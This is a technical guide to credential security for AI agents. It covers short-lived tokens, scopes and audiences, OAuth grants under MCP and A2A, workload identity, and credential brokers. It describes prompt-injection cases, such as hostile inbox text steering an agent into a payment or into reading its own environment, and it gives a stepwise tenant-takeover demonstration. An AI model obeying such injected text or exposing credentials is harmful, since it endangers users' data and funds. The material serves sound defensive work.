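Two of the assumptions make short tokens look safer than they are. One is that a token leaks at a random age. An agent that requests a token for each task may print it to a log seconds later, with almost its whole life left. A thief who starts using a fresh 15-minute token five minutes after it leaks has 10 minutes left, three times the model's average.

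The model also leaves out clock leeway. With three minutes of leeway and a five-minute delay, a copy of the five-minute token works 60% of the time instead of never, and the average usable time across all copies is 0.9 minutes. For the 60-minute token, the share of copies that work rises only from 92% to 97%. A company that shortens its tokens to five minutes without checking the leeway may get less protection than it expects.

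### How a thief gets around the expiry

The model applies to a thief who has one copy of one token. An attacker who still controls the agent can have it request new ones. If an attacker uses hostile text to control the invoice agent for six hours, they can use 24 successive 15-minute tokens. The short lifetime helps only once the owner regains control, because any copied token then stops working within 15 minutes.

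Often such an attacker doesn't need to copy a token at all. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, describe how this could happen to an agent much like the invoice agent:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains hostile text asking for a payment.
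3. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed only reading.
4. The finance agent calls the payment service with its own valid credential, and the service carries out the payment.

A short expiry doesn't address the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The program is supposed to hold the credential, and only the request is wrong. The misuse could take seconds, and every credential involved could be new.

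A leaked refresh token also restores long access. Suppose a thief finds a 15-minute access token and a 30-day refresh token in the same day-old log. The access token has expired. By the formula, the refresh token has a 97% chance of working and remains usable for another 14 days on average, unless the issuer has another check. A bootstrap secret with no expiry is worse. The model should therefore use the lifetime of the longest-lived credential the thief can reach. A team that shortens the lifetime of its access tokens but leaves a client secret in a .env file gains little protection against anyone who can read that file.

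The agent needs some way to identify itself before it has a token, so the team can't remove every such credential. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this first credential prove only which program is asking, and that the issuer grant permission to act only after considering the user, the policy and the requested call. Someone who steals the first credential then can't use it directly on the billing service, but the issuer's policy must still be strict enough to refuse the thief's requests.

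Even a few minutes can be enough for a large theft. A script that sends five requests a second can send 1,000 in 3.3 minutes. If the billing service returns 100 invoices per request, that is 100,000 invoices, which may be the company's entire archive. Limiting the number of requests would protect the archive better than shortening the token's lifetime further.

A thief can also use a short-lived token to create a longer-lived credential. If the token permits its holder to create API keys, one request is enough to get a static key. In one of Microsoft's cases, the intruders did something similar when they added their own credentials to an application.

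### Why scope and audience have to be narrow too

In the model, all working tokens are equally bad to lose. The real damage depends on what the token permits and where. Consider three versions of a 15-minute token in the hands of a thief who has 3.3 minutes:

- With the scope `invoices:read` and the audience `billing-api`, the thief can copy invoices.
- If the scope also includes `invoices:write`, the thief can change the bank details on them, and the customers may pay the wrong account weeks after the token has expired.
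- With full administrative scope and no audience, the thief can try every service that trusts the issuer, and may be able to create a permanent account on one of them.

All three expire at the same moment, but only the first limits what the thief leaves behind.

Restricting a token's audience is most useful when a short expiry does almost nothing. Suppose the agent sends a token to a malicious MCP server. The server can forward the token to the billing service within a second, so D is practically zero and even a five-minute token will rarely have expired. If the token's aud claim names only the MCP server, the billing service refuses it regardless of its age. This works only if the billing service checks aud and the issuer makes a separate token for each service.

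Scopes are harder to get right because the usual ones are broad. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) contrasts access to a whole calendar with `read:calendar:availability`, which would let a travel agent find a free date without learning about medical appointments. But even a scope for a single action can cover too much. Surapani and colleagues point out that `email.send` doesn't limit the recipients or the content, and `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task needs.

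The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets a client request more precise access. The invoice agent, for example, might request only one customer's unpaid invoices from November 2026. The user's instruction still has to be translated into those terms, which Surapani and colleagues consider an unsolved problem. If the model does the translation, hostile text may cause it to request more access than the task needs.

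Narrow tokens also give less protection when the attacker controls the agent, because the attacker can make it request every token it is allowed to have. The exposure then depends on the total access the issuer will grant the agent, so limits belong in the issuer's policy as well as in each token.

### What short lifetimes cost

Shorter-lived tokens require more requests to the issuer. An agent that works continuously needs 24 × 60 / L tokens a day, where L is the token lifetime in minutes. That is 96 tokens at 15 minutes and 288 at five. The table shows the number of requests for 1,000 such agents, along with two other drawbacks of a short expiry. Its figures apply if each agent renews its token only when it expires and the service rejects expired tokens immediately.

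| Token lifetime | Tokens per day | Agents that a 10-minute issuer outage interrupts | Share of the lifetime lost if the service's clock is 2 minutes fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 24,000 | 17% | 3% |
| 15 minutes | 96,000 | 67% | 13% |
| 5 minutes | 288,000 | 100% | 40% |

The load on the issuer is the smallest of these problems, since even 288,000 tokens a day averages only 3.3 a second. But the requests may come in bursts. If an operator restarts all 1,000 agents at 9:00, their five-minute tokens all expire at 9:05, and the issuer gets 1,000 requests at once. Issuing a separate token for each service also multiplies the load, so 1,000 agents that each use four services would need 1,152,000 five-minute tokens a day.

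Outages are a more serious problem. The chance that an agent's token lasts through a 10-minute outage is 1 − 10/L, where L is the token's lifetime in minutes. The same formula gives the chance that a stolen token still works for a thief who waits 10 minutes. A lifetime of 10 minutes or less therefore stops that thief in every case, but it also stops every agent during the outage.

Agents can reduce interruptions from outages by renewing their tokens early. If they replace each 15-minute token after 7.5 minutes, a 10-minute outage interrupts 33% of them instead of 67%, but the number of tokens doubles to 192,000 a day. Early renewal also helps a thief. Any token copied from the agent is at most 7.5 minutes old, so it still works five minutes later and has an average of 6.25 minutes left, nearly twice as long as without early renewal. Renewing early is probably still right for agents whose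 work can't stop, but it removes some of the protection that a short expiry provides.

A service can reject a valid token if its clock is wrong. If the clock is two minutes fast, the service rejects a five-minute token after three minutes. If the clock is two minutes slow and the service checks nbf (the "not before" time), it rejects a new token for the first two minutes. Allowing some leeway fixes both problems, but it also gives a thief longer to use a stolen token. Keeping the clocks accurate is better, because the leeway can then be a few seconds.

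The hardest problem to remove is the mismatch between how long a token lasts and how long its task takes. If the invoice agent needs 40 minutes for its summary, it uses three 15-minute tokens. If it finishes in two minutes, its token stays valid for another 13 with no legitimate use. Surapani and colleagues describe both cases as parts of "authorization decay", in which permission that was right at the start of a task becomes excessive or out of date as the work goes on.

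An agent whose token expires halfway through a task may leave some records changed and others not. If the agent can renew the token itself, it can continue, but the issuer may then have no record of what the user originally approved. If a person has to approve each renewal, an overnight job stops until morning. Frequent requests also lead people to approve without reading or to choose a broad "remember my approval" option, the same habit that filled Claude Code's settings files with tokens.

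Surapani and colleagues list several measures that tie the permission to the task instead of a fixed time. An issuer can limit how many times the agent may use a credential, end the permission when the task finishes, or require fresh approval before an action with serious consequences. For the two-minute invoice job, ending the permission with the task would remove the 13 unused minutes without making longer jobs harder. But somebody has to tell the issuer that the task is over, and a service that checks JWTs without contacting the issuer will still accept the token until it expires.

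### Default lifetimes

Most large issuers set their tokens to expire after about an hour. In 2025, Microsoft Entra ID normally gave each access token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes to spread out renewals. Google Cloud's access tokens for service accounts lasted an hour by default. So did the temporary credentials a program gets by assuming a role in AWS, although the program could request as little as 15 minutes.

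With a five-minute delay before the thief uses it, a stolen one-hour token has a 92% chance of still working and gives an average of 25 minutes of access, as the first table shows. For Entra ID's average lifetime of 75 minutes, the figures are 93% and 33 minutes. These default lifetimes protect well against someone who finds a token in yesterday's log, but poorly against an automated thief. They are reasonable for general use, since a shorter default would make every customer more dependent on the issuer, but an agent that reads untrusted text and handles payments is a good candidate for a token lifetime of 15 minutes or less.

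Vendors can change their defaults, and administrators can often override them, so a team should check the lifetimes of its own tokens. OAuth responses normally give the lifetime in seconds as `expires_in`. For a JWT, the lifetime in seconds is `exp` minus `iat`.

### The Agent2Agent protocol leaves the lifetime open

Agents increasingly call other agents as well as ordinary services. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent send another a task, with a credential in the web request, and receive the result. Two analyses criticise the protocol for not limiting how long those credentials last.

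Louck and colleagues write that A2A's tokens "lack enforced expiration" and are sometimes valid for hours, so a thief could repeat a delegated action such as a hotel booking. Of the two other agent communication protocols they compare it with, the Agent Communication Protocol recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them, and CORAL uses JWTs that last 24 hours by default. In the model, a thief who takes five minutes to use a stolen 24-hour token succeeds in 99.7% of cases and can keep using it for almost 12 hours on average.

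Louck and colleagues took the finding on A2A from earlier literature and ran experiments only on the other two protocols. Their paper also describes A2A as using "short-lived JWTs". Both descriptions can be true if A2A deployments often use short-lived tokens but the protocol doesn't require them.

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) agree with Louck and colleagues that A2A sets no strict expiry for tokens, even for sensitive operations, and that its token scopes are too coarse. This adds less support than an independent finding would, because Anbiaee and colleagues took their list of threats from existing publications, including an earlier paper by Louck and colleagues. They based their risk ratings on the protocols' design and expert judgement, and had no incident data.

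Since the first analysis, A2A has reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, but the criticism of credential lifetimes still holds. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, by the A2A Protocol Working Group, requires agents to treat credentials as secrets. Its security guidance says that credentials "SHOULD be rotated periodically" and that agents should have a way to revoke them. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation. The guidance also sets no maximum lifetime, so two agents could follow it while using the ten-year token from the unsafe invoice skill.

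Version 1.0 added a way for an agent to pause mid-task and ask for permission it doesn't have. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) examines what happens next. If another agent assigned the task, the request can pass up the chain until it reaches a person. The current working draft of the specification does not specify what the resulting credential permits, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. It says that agents must not assume the credential covers later messages in the same task, unless the issuer, the agent's own software or an extension to the protocol provides for that.

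AGNTCY develops identity software for agents and so has an interest in pointing out this gap, but it quotes the draft directly and describes the omission as deliberate. The omission makes sense because A2A defines how agents exchange messages, while the issuer decides how long a token lasts. In an early version of the specification, Google had already placed obtaining credentials outside the protocol. The JWT standard similarly leaves exp optional. The analyses are right that A2A doesn't guarantee short lifetimes, but a company can still have them by configuring its issuer. This is harder when its agents work with those of another company, whose issuer may have different settings.

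Two proposals would fill the gap. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, an internet standards body, suggests using transaction tokens with A2A. These tokens would last minutes and have no wider scope than the token they came from. AGNTCY gives an example of a token tied to a single task. It permits the agent only to restart one payment service, and it expires 30 minutes after the agent asks for approval. AGNTCY's software doesn't issue such tokens yet, but it can check an administrator's rules each time an agent calls a tool, so a change to the rules can take effect on the next call even if the agent's token is far from expiring.

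## How is a token issued at runtime?

An agent that uses short-lived tokens needs a reliable way to get new ones. OAuth defines several ways to do this, called grants, which differ in who approves the agent's access and what the issuer checks before providing a token. The billing service checks the access token the same way whichever grant was used.

### An agent acting for itself

The nightly invoice job runs when nobody is there to approve anything. It can use the client credentials grant, with which a program requests access in its own name. An administrator registers the program with the issuer beforehand and sets the limits of its access. MCP has an optional extension for this grant, and Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* recommends these steps:

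1. The program writes a JWT called a client assertion and signs it with its own private key. The iss and sub claims both name the program, aud names the issuer, and exp is a few minutes away.
2. The program sends the assertion to the issuer and names the service it wants to use.
3. The issuer checks the signature with the public key that the administrator registered, and returns an access token for that service.
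4. The program sends the access token to the service with each request.

The program proves to the issuer that it holds the registered private key, and the service then accepts the program based on the issuer's signature. The program repeats these steps shortly before the access token expires, so it needs no refresh token.

The assertion's aud claim may contain only the issuer's identifier. An older standard also allowed the web address where the issuer hands out tokens. According to Jones (2026) in *JWT Client Auth Updates*, such rules were tightened because researchers at the University of Stuttgart found that ambiguous audience values made several OAuth specifications vulnerable. If an assertion doesn't clearly name one issuer, a malicious issuer may be able to present it to an honest one and pose as the program.

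In a simpler version of the grant, the program sends a client secret instead of an assertion. The MCP documentation recommends assertions because they expire quickly, while a stolen secret works until somebody replaces it. The short expiry helps if a thief intercepts a request, but not if the thief can read the program's files, because the private key lasts as long as a secret would, and the documentation's sample code loads it from a file or an environment variable. The sample for client secrets has `clientSecret: "s3cr3t"` in the source code, although the same page warns against storing secrets there. The value is a placeholder, as was the key in the Figma setup guide.

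The samples also set the issuer's name in advance. Otherwise, a malicious MCP server could name an attacker's issuer, and the program would send its client secret there. The July 2026 revision of MCP forbids clients from using one issuer's credentials with another, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The grant has been part of OAuth 2.0 since 2012. The MCP extension has a stable version dated 28 July 2026, but perhaps few products support it. Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, reported in July that MCP's list of compatible clients included none that supported the extension, and that ChatGPT and Claude didn't support machine-to-machine grants. For now it mainly suits agents that a company writes itself.

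### An agent acting for a user

Suppose an accountant, Maria, asks a desktop assistant for her customers' unpaid invoices, which it can reach through a remote MCP server. The assistant should get only the data Maria may see, so she has to approve its access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification of 28 July, uses OAuth's authorization code flow to get her approval. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that this version was still current in September. In the steps below, the client is the part of the assistant that makes network requests.

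1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server answers with a 401 error that gives the address of a file about the server and usually the scope that the request needs.
2. The client reads the file to learn which issuer the server trusts, and downloads that issuer's own description.
3. The client generates a random string, the verifier, and computes its hash, the challenge. It opens Maria's browser at the issuer's login page and passes on the challenge, the scope and the address of the MCP server.
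4. Maria logs in and approves the request. The client never sees her password.
5. The issuer sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
6. The client sends the code and the verifier to the issuer. The issuer hashes the verifier, compares the result with the challenge from step 3, and returns an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
7. The client repeats its first request with the access token.

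The verifier and challenge belong to a technique named PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). With the method that MCP requires,

challenge = Base64url(SHA-256(verifier))

Another program on Maria's computer might intercept the code in step 5, but it couldn't redeem the code without the verifier, which the client hasn't yet sent to anyone. Knowing the challenge doesn't help, because nobody has a practical way to recover a random input from its SHA-256 hash. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to stop if the issuer doesn't declare support for PKCE. PKCE protects only the code, and the access token that follows is an ordinary bearer token.

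Maria proves her identity to the issuer, and the client proves that it is the program that started the login, but not which program it is. The client's identifier is normally a web address where the issuer finds a description of the client. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that this identifies a client without authenticating a particular copy of it. A program that receives its code at a local address on Maria's computer could claim to be a well-known assistant, so the specification recommends that the issuer display an extra warning in such cases.

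The July revision also addresses an attack in which one issuer tricks a client into sending it a code issued by another. If the issuer includes its name in the response at step 5, the client must compare that name with the issuer it chose at step 2. But the specification only recommends that issuers include the name. If the name is missing and the issuer never announced that it would send one, the client continues without the check.

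The specification still allows some of the problems it is meant to reduce. Like A2A, it recommends short-lived access tokens without setting a maximum lifetime. It also lets permissions accumulate. If Maria's assistant later tries to change an invoice, the server returns a 403 error that names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token. Under the specification, that request should include the new scope and all the earlier ones, so that the client doesn't lose access it still needs. An assistant that needed `invoices:write` once may therefore keep requesting it for the rest of a long session. Dissanayaka adds that OAuth can establish that Maria approved the wider access, but not that the agent had a good reason to request it.

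Local servers are a larger gap. The specification applies only to MCP servers that a client reaches over the web, and even for those it is optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine should instead take their credentials "from the environment", which in practice often means the env field of the configuration file, where many of the leaked MCP credentials were.

### One token for one service

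In steps 3 and 6, the client sends the issuer the MCP server's address in the `resource` parameter, which OAuth's Resource Indicators standard (RFC 8707) defines. The issuer uses this address to restrict the token to that server, normally through the `aud` claim. Each server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it, so a malicious server can't reuse Maria's token elsewhere.

The client has to send the parameter even if the issuer ignores it. An issuer that ignores it may put the same general audience in every token. An MCP server that checks for its own audience will then refuse the token and the connection will fail, while a server that skips this check will accept tokens meant for other servers.

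An MCP server often has to call another service to do its work, as when the server in this example fetches invoices from the billing service. MCP forbids the easiest solution, which is to pass on the token the server received from Maria's assistant. This practice, called token passthrough, works only if the billing service accepts tokens addressed to other services. Any server that receives one of Maria's tokens from the same issuer can then try it at the billing service. The log would also show her assistant as the caller instead of the MCP server, which makes theft harder to investigate.

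Model Context Protocol's rules allow the MCP server to act as an OAuth client and get a separate token for the billing service. It could use the client credentials grant, but the token would then carry the access of the server's own account, which probably covers every customer's invoices because the server works for the whole accounts team. If the server mistakenly requested invoices that Maria isn't allowed to see, the billing service would return them anyway. To avoid another confused deputy problem, the new token has to identify Maria as the user the request is for.

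### Trading a token for a narrower one

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a published standard also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. Ganesan explains that the exchange can carry both a subject, the person on whose behalf the request is made, and an actor, the program making it. For Maria's invoices, it would work like this:

1. The MCP server sends the issuer Maria's access token as the subject token, along with a token that identifies the server as the actor. It asks for a token with the audience `billing-api` and the scope `invoices:read`.
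2. The issuer checks both tokens and decides whether this server may act for Maria.
3. If so, the issuer returns a new token, which the server sends to the billing service.

The new token might contain these claims:

```
{"iss": "billing-auth", "sub": "maria", "aud": "billing-api",
 "scope": "invoices:read", "iat": 1796353200, "exp": 1796354100,
 "act": {"sub": "billing-mcp",
         "act": {"sub": "desktop-assistant"}}}
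```

The `sub` claim still identifies Maria, so the billing service can apply her limits. The outer `act` claim identifies the program that is acting now, and the inner one identifies the program before it. Without an `act` claim, the new token would look as if Maria had made the request herself. The new token doesn't include the `invoices:write` permission, even if Maria's original token did.

The issuer's policy determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one, when it expires, and whether revoking Maria's original token also revokes the tokens derived from it. The format doesn't require the new token to be narrower, so a carelessly written policy could let a server exchange a narrow token for a broad one.

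Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, lists other drawbacks of the standard. Each hop needs a working connection to an issuer, and the standard has no field for exactly what a person approved. *HDP* proposes a single token that carries a signed record of the whole chain, which any recipient can check offline. But the token only records the approved scope, and each application has to enforce that scope itself. The proposed token and the standard could be used together.

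MCP doesn't yet specify how a server should get a token for the next service it calls. The blog post *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, May 2026) mentions an open request for MCP to support token exchange and says companies are improvising in the meantime. The July specification still requires only that this token be separate from the one the server received.

### When the employer decides

A company with 500 employees and ten MCP servers could face 5,000 approvals, not counting renewals. InfoQ (2026) reports that MCP users consider the repeated prompts a major problem in large organisations. The employer also loses oversight. Parecki (2026) explains in *ID JWT Authz Grant* that when one application connects directly to another through OAuth, the connection isn't visible to the identity provider that handles the company's logins.

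The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant moves the decision to that identity provider. It combines token exchange with an older grant in which a program trades a signed JWT for an access token:

1. Maria logs in to her assistant through her employer's identity provider, and the assistant receives a token that confirms who she is.
2. The assistant sends this token to the identity provider and asks for access to the invoice server.
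3. The identity provider checks whether an administrator has approved that access for Maria. If so, it returns a signed JWT, known as an ID-JAG, for the issuer that protects the invoice server.
4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to that issuer, which already trusts the identity provider for logins. The issuer returns an access token for the invoice server.

Maria sees no approval page after her normal login. Her employer vouches for her to the other company's issuer, and an administrator can add or withdraw access for everyone in one place. Withdrawing access stops new ID-JAGs, but an access token the assistant already has may keep working until it expires.

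The draft standard is still changing. The IETF (2026) announced version 04 on 21 May. But according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), MCP's extension reached stable status in June, with Okta as the first identity provider to support it and Anthropic and VS Code among the first on the client side. Companies that adopt the extension now may have to adjust their software when the IETF finishes the standard.

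Without an approval page, users lose a chance to catch suspicious requests. A user who is asked to approve access to the payroll system while summarising invoices might notice that something is wrong. If an administrator approved both systems months ago, hostile text could direct the assistant to payroll without the issuer prompting the user. Ganesan also notes that the grant depends on the user's login session and gives the service no evidence about the agent's key or the machine the agent runs on.

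### The first credential

A developer might remove the ten-year token from the invoice skill, set up the client credentials grant, and write the client secret into SKILL.md. The file still contains a credential, and anyone who copies it can keep requesting 15-minute tokens. The secret may even give a thief more access than the old token, which permitted only `invoices:read`, because the thief can use it to request every permission the issuer allows the program. The only improvement is easier revocation, since cancelling the secret at the issuer ends the thief's access within about 15 minutes.

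Workload identity removes this bootstrap secret by replacing it with proof of where the program runs. Large cloud providers offer it under names such as managed identity. A typical setup works as follows:

1. An administrator gives a machine or container an identity and tells the issuer to treat that identity as invoice-skill.
2. The program asks the cloud platform for proof, at an address that it can reach only from inside that machine or container.
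3. The platform started the machine, so it already knows which identity belongs to it. It returns a short-lived JWT, signed with the platform's own key.
4. The program sends this JWT to the issuer in place of a client assertion. The issuer checks the platform's signature and returns an access token.

The developer has no secret to paste into a file, because the platform confirms the program's identity to the issuer, and the issuer confirms it to the billing service. SPIFFE, an open standard, works similarly on a company's own servers, where a local service checks details of the requesting process, such as its user account or container, before issuing an identity document. MCP's official Python library can already use such proof through a setting, described in Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, that accepts a ready-made JWT from workload identity.

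Surapani and colleagues point out that this method identifies the running program but not the user or task behind a request. Ganesan adds that it works poorly on developers' laptops, where no platform can verify the machine in the same way. On a server, any code on the same machine or in the same container can usually get the proof. If the agent can run shell commands there, hostile text could make the agent request the proof and exchange it for a token. The code that requests tokens should therefore run in a separate container with its own identity.

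### One secret for up to 250 agents

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each AI agent its own identity and permissions, but not its own credentials. According to Microsoft's documentation, the credentials belong to a shared blueprint, which obtains tokens for all the agents created from it. Datadog Security Labs' three-post series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) examined what happens if an attacker controls a blueprint.

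One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, which is an organisation's own Entra directory of accounts. An agent signs in through two requests. The first sends Entra the blueprint's credential and the identifier of the chosen agent, and returns an intermediate token. The second exchanges that token for an access token in the agent's name. Anyone who has the blueprint's secret can put the identifier of any of that blueprint's agents in the first request.

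Datadog Security Labs demonstrated the danger with two test tenants, representing a company and its subsidiary:

1. The attacker controlled an account in the company's tenant that could manage agents, and used it to add a new secret to a blueprint named People Team Agents.
2. The blueprint had no agents in that tenant. A guest account revealed the subsidiary's domain, and the new secret also worked there, because the subsidiary had an agent made from the same blueprint.
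3. That agent helped employees who couldn't log in, so it had permission to create temporary passes for user accounts. The attacker obtained a token in its name.
4. With that token, the attacker created an eight-hour pass for an administrator's account. The pass bypassed both the password and the second login factor, and gave the attacker full control of the subsidiary's tenant.

The access tokens lasted about an hour, but the secret used to obtain them was valid for 454 days, from 8 May 2026 to 5 August 2027. An attacker with the secret could have obtained nearly 10,900 tokens in succession over that period, though one was enough to take over the administrator's account.

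This was a demonstration, and Datadog sells monitoring software that detects such attacks. The attacker also began with a powerful administrator role, though a thief who found an existing blueprint secret in a configuration file could have skipped the first step. Ordinary Entra applications carry the same risk, as Datadog acknowledges, but each has one identity per tenant, so a single secret usually exposes fewer sets of permissions.

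Datadog Security Labs recommends replacing blueprint secrets with certificates or with federated credentials, which let a blueprint rely on proof from another identity system. It reports that Microsoft also advises against secrets for privileged blueprints. Replacing secrets would keep them from leaking through files, but it wouldn't have stopped the attacker in the demonstration, who added a new secret. Companies also need to restrict who can add credentials and limit each agent's permissions.

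The subsidiary would have had trouble noticing the danger because an organisation that uses another tenant's blueprint can't see which credentials the blueprint has. The organisation's sign-in logs show when a blueprint uses a secret, but they won't show an attacker's spare secret until the attacker uses it.

### Comparing the credentials

Surapani and colleagues compare six kinds of credential that an agent might use. Their ratings are judgements based on published work, not measurements.

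| Credential | How narrow it can be | How someone withdraws it | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | One account or endpoint | By hand, at irregular intervals | No link to a task, a user or a time limit |
| OAuth token for a user | Scope, audience and resource | Depends on the setup | Scopes are too coarse for tasks in ordinary language |
| Login assertion | Facts about the user | By ending the login session | Identifies the user without authorising the action |
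| Key-bound token | As narrow as the underlying token | Through the token or its key | Proves possession of a key, not that the action fits the task |
| Workload identity | One program or environment | Lasts a short time and is easy to rotate | Doesn't identify the user |
| Decentralised identity credential | Individual claims | Depends on the system | Rules for trust and revocation are still immature |

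They conclude that no single type is enough and recommend combining them. The nightly invoice job needs only workload identity to get started and a narrow OAuth token for the billing service. Maria's assistant also needs her approval, or her employer's, because it acts for her. Neither combination can express a limit such as "only the invoices this summary needs" unless the billing service offers a scope that narrow.

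### The invoice skill in its safe form

The new SKILL.md names the service and the permission, and contains no credential:

```
# Invoice summary
Service: billing-api
Permission needed: invoices:read
1. Call the tool list_unpaid_invoices.
2. Group the invoices by customer and list the oldest first.
```

The developer can publish this file safely. Someone who installs it has to register their own copy of the agent with their own issuer, which takes more work than using a pasted token. The tool runs as a separate program in its own container:

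```
SERVICE = "billing-api"
SCOPE   = "invoices:read"
token, expires = none, 0             # in memory only

function current_token():
    if now() > expires - 120:        # under two minutes left
        reply = ask_issuer(proof = platform_proof(),
                           resource = SERVICE, scope = SCOPE)
        if reply.ok and reply.expires_in <= 900:
            token   = reply.access_token
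            expires = now() + reply.expires_in
    if now() >= expires:
        stop("billing-api is unavailable")
    return token

function list_unpaid_invoices():
    reply = get(SERVICE, "unpaid invoices", bearer = current_token())
    return reply.invoices            # no headers, no token
```

If the job starts at 03:00 UTC on 4 December 2026, the issuer returns a token with these claims:

```
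{"iss": "billing-auth", "sub": "invoice-skill", "aud": "billing-api",
 "scope": "invoices:read", "iat": 1796353200, "nbf": 1796353200,
 "exp": 1796354100, "jti": "inv-0412"}
```

The token expires at 03:15. On the first call after 03:13, the program requests a new token, which replaces the old one in memory. The model decides when to call the tool, but it can't choose the service or the scope, which are fixed in the program. The permissions line in SKILL.md is only documentation, so an attacker who changes it to `invoices:write` doesn't gain write access. Even changing the program itself wouldn't grant that access if the administrator registered invoice-skill for reading only.

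The program fails closed, meaning it stops when it can't get a valid token. Suppose the issuer is down from 03:10 to 03:20. The tool works until the old token expires at 03:15, then returns an error for five minutes. A static key in a configuration file would cover that gap, but it would have to stay valid all year for the sake of a few short outages, and anyone who found it could bypass the issuer. The 900-second limit in the code also makes the program refuse long-lived tokens, such as ten-year tokens from a misconfigured issuer.

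The error message is deliberately vague because the model will read it. A more detailed message might include the failed request and its Authorization header, which would leak the token in the same way as the forgotten print statement. The developer can send details to a separate log if the program removes the token first.

On Maria's laptop, most of this program could stay the same. The function `ask_issuer` would open her browser for the first login and then use a refresh token to renew her access. Unless she wanted to log in again after every restart, the program would have to store that token, preferably in the operating system's protected store rather than a file. If the token leaks anyway, rotation limits the damage. Each time the program uses its refresh token, the issuer replaces it and cancels the old one. If a thief and the program both use the same token, the issuer receives it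 twice and can revoke the access. The Model Context Protocol requires issuers to rotate the refresh tokens of clients like this one, which have no secret or key of their own.

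## Can an agent use a token without seeing it?

In the safe version of the invoice skill, a separate program held the token and the model saw only the invoices. That works for one service with one purpose-built tool, but a coding agent writes its own commands and calls many services, some of which accept only static keys. Two measures, used alongside short expiry, protect credentials in these cases too. A credential broker is a separate program that holds credentials for many services and adds them to the agent's requests after the agent sends them. A sender-constrained token works only with a private key, so someone who copies the token alone can't use it.

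### One invoice request through a broker

Suppose an administrator gives the broker this rule, adapted from an example in fnox's *Credential proxy*, the documentation of an open-source broker:

```
secret  = "BILLING_TOKEN"
domain  = "billing-api"
header  = "authorization"
methods = ["GET"]
paths   = ["/invoices"]
```

The agent runs in a sandbox where the variable BILLING_TOKEN contains a meaningless placeholder, because many programs won't start without some value there. A request for the unpaid invoices then goes like this:

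1. The agent runs an ordinary command that requests `/invoices?status=unpaid` from billing-api, with the placeholder in the Authorization header.
2. The sandbox sends all its outgoing traffic to the broker. Web traffic is encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt it. It can do this because the administrator set up the sandbox to trust the broker's certificates.
3. The broker compares the request with the rule. The destination, method, path and header all match.
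4. The broker takes the real token from its vault, or requests a new one from the issuer, and puts it in place of the placeholder.
5. The broker sends the request to the billing service over a new encrypted connection and returns the answer to the agent.

If hostile text leads the agent to list its environment variables, the attacker gets only the placeholder. If the agent sends the placeholder to an attacker's website, the broker finds no rule for that site and, by default in fnox, blocks the request. An attempt to change an invoice also fails because the rule allows only GET requests, which normally just read data.

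The broker must run somewhere the agent can't reach. According to fnox, its proxy doesn't stop the same user from getting access in other ways. On a laptop where the agent and the broker share an account, the agent may be able to open the password manager where the broker gets its keys.

### Static keys in the vault

A broker also helps with services that don't issue short-lived tokens. Suppose the billing company offers only a static key that can read, change and delete invoices. The administrator puts the key in the broker's vault and keeps the same rule, so the agent can only read invoices.

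A key is just as powerful after it is moved into a vault or behind a proxy. Ganesan points out that it is still a bearer token, so anyone who gets it out of the vault can use it without the broker. An older copy in a Git history would work too, so a team that moves a key into a vault should replace it with a new one at the same time.

Keys are also easier to replace when the vault holds the only copy, because the owner of a leaked key doesn't have to search scripts for other copies. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, part of the documentation for the company's hosted agents, explains that the system rereads credentials periodically, so a new key reaches running agents without a restart.

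### What the agent can read at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's hosted agents used to run in the same container as their credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection therefore "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". Anthropic considered narrower tokens, but thought this meant assuming Claude couldn't do certain things with them, which might stop being true as models improve. It moved the tokens out of the container instead.

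The sandbox no longer holds the tokens for MCP servers. A proxy outside the sandbox fetches them from the vault and makes the call. For command-line programs that read a key from an environment variable, the sandbox holds a placeholder, and Anthropic's system inserts the real key as the request leaves.

The documentation also describes where this protection ends:

- The system replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests. If a program in the sandbox uses a stored client secret to request an access token, the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to request the token elsewhere and store it in the vault.
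- Some services, including Amazon's cloud, expect the client to compute a signature from the secret. A program that computes one from the placeholder gets an invalid signature.
- Unless the customer chooses otherwise, the system inserts the key into the body of a request as well as its headers. Hostile text could then have the agent post the placeholder as a comment on a permitted site, where it would appear as the real key. Limiting the key to headers prevents this.

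Customers also choose which sites may receive each key. Anthropic strongly recommends a fixed list, but allows an "unrestricted" setting for programs whose destinations the customer can't predict. With that setting, the sandbox's network policy is the only limit on where the key can go, according to Anthropic's technical reference. Pluto Security, which tested the service, found that the network controls worked but the default policy allowed access to the whole internet. If both settings were unrestricted, an agent that sent the placeholder to an attacker's server would deliver the real key.

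OpenAI has a similar feature for the containers where its models run commands. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, the model and the container receive only a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate program inserts the value for approved destinations. These containers have no outgoing network access by default, and an administrator has to approve each domain.

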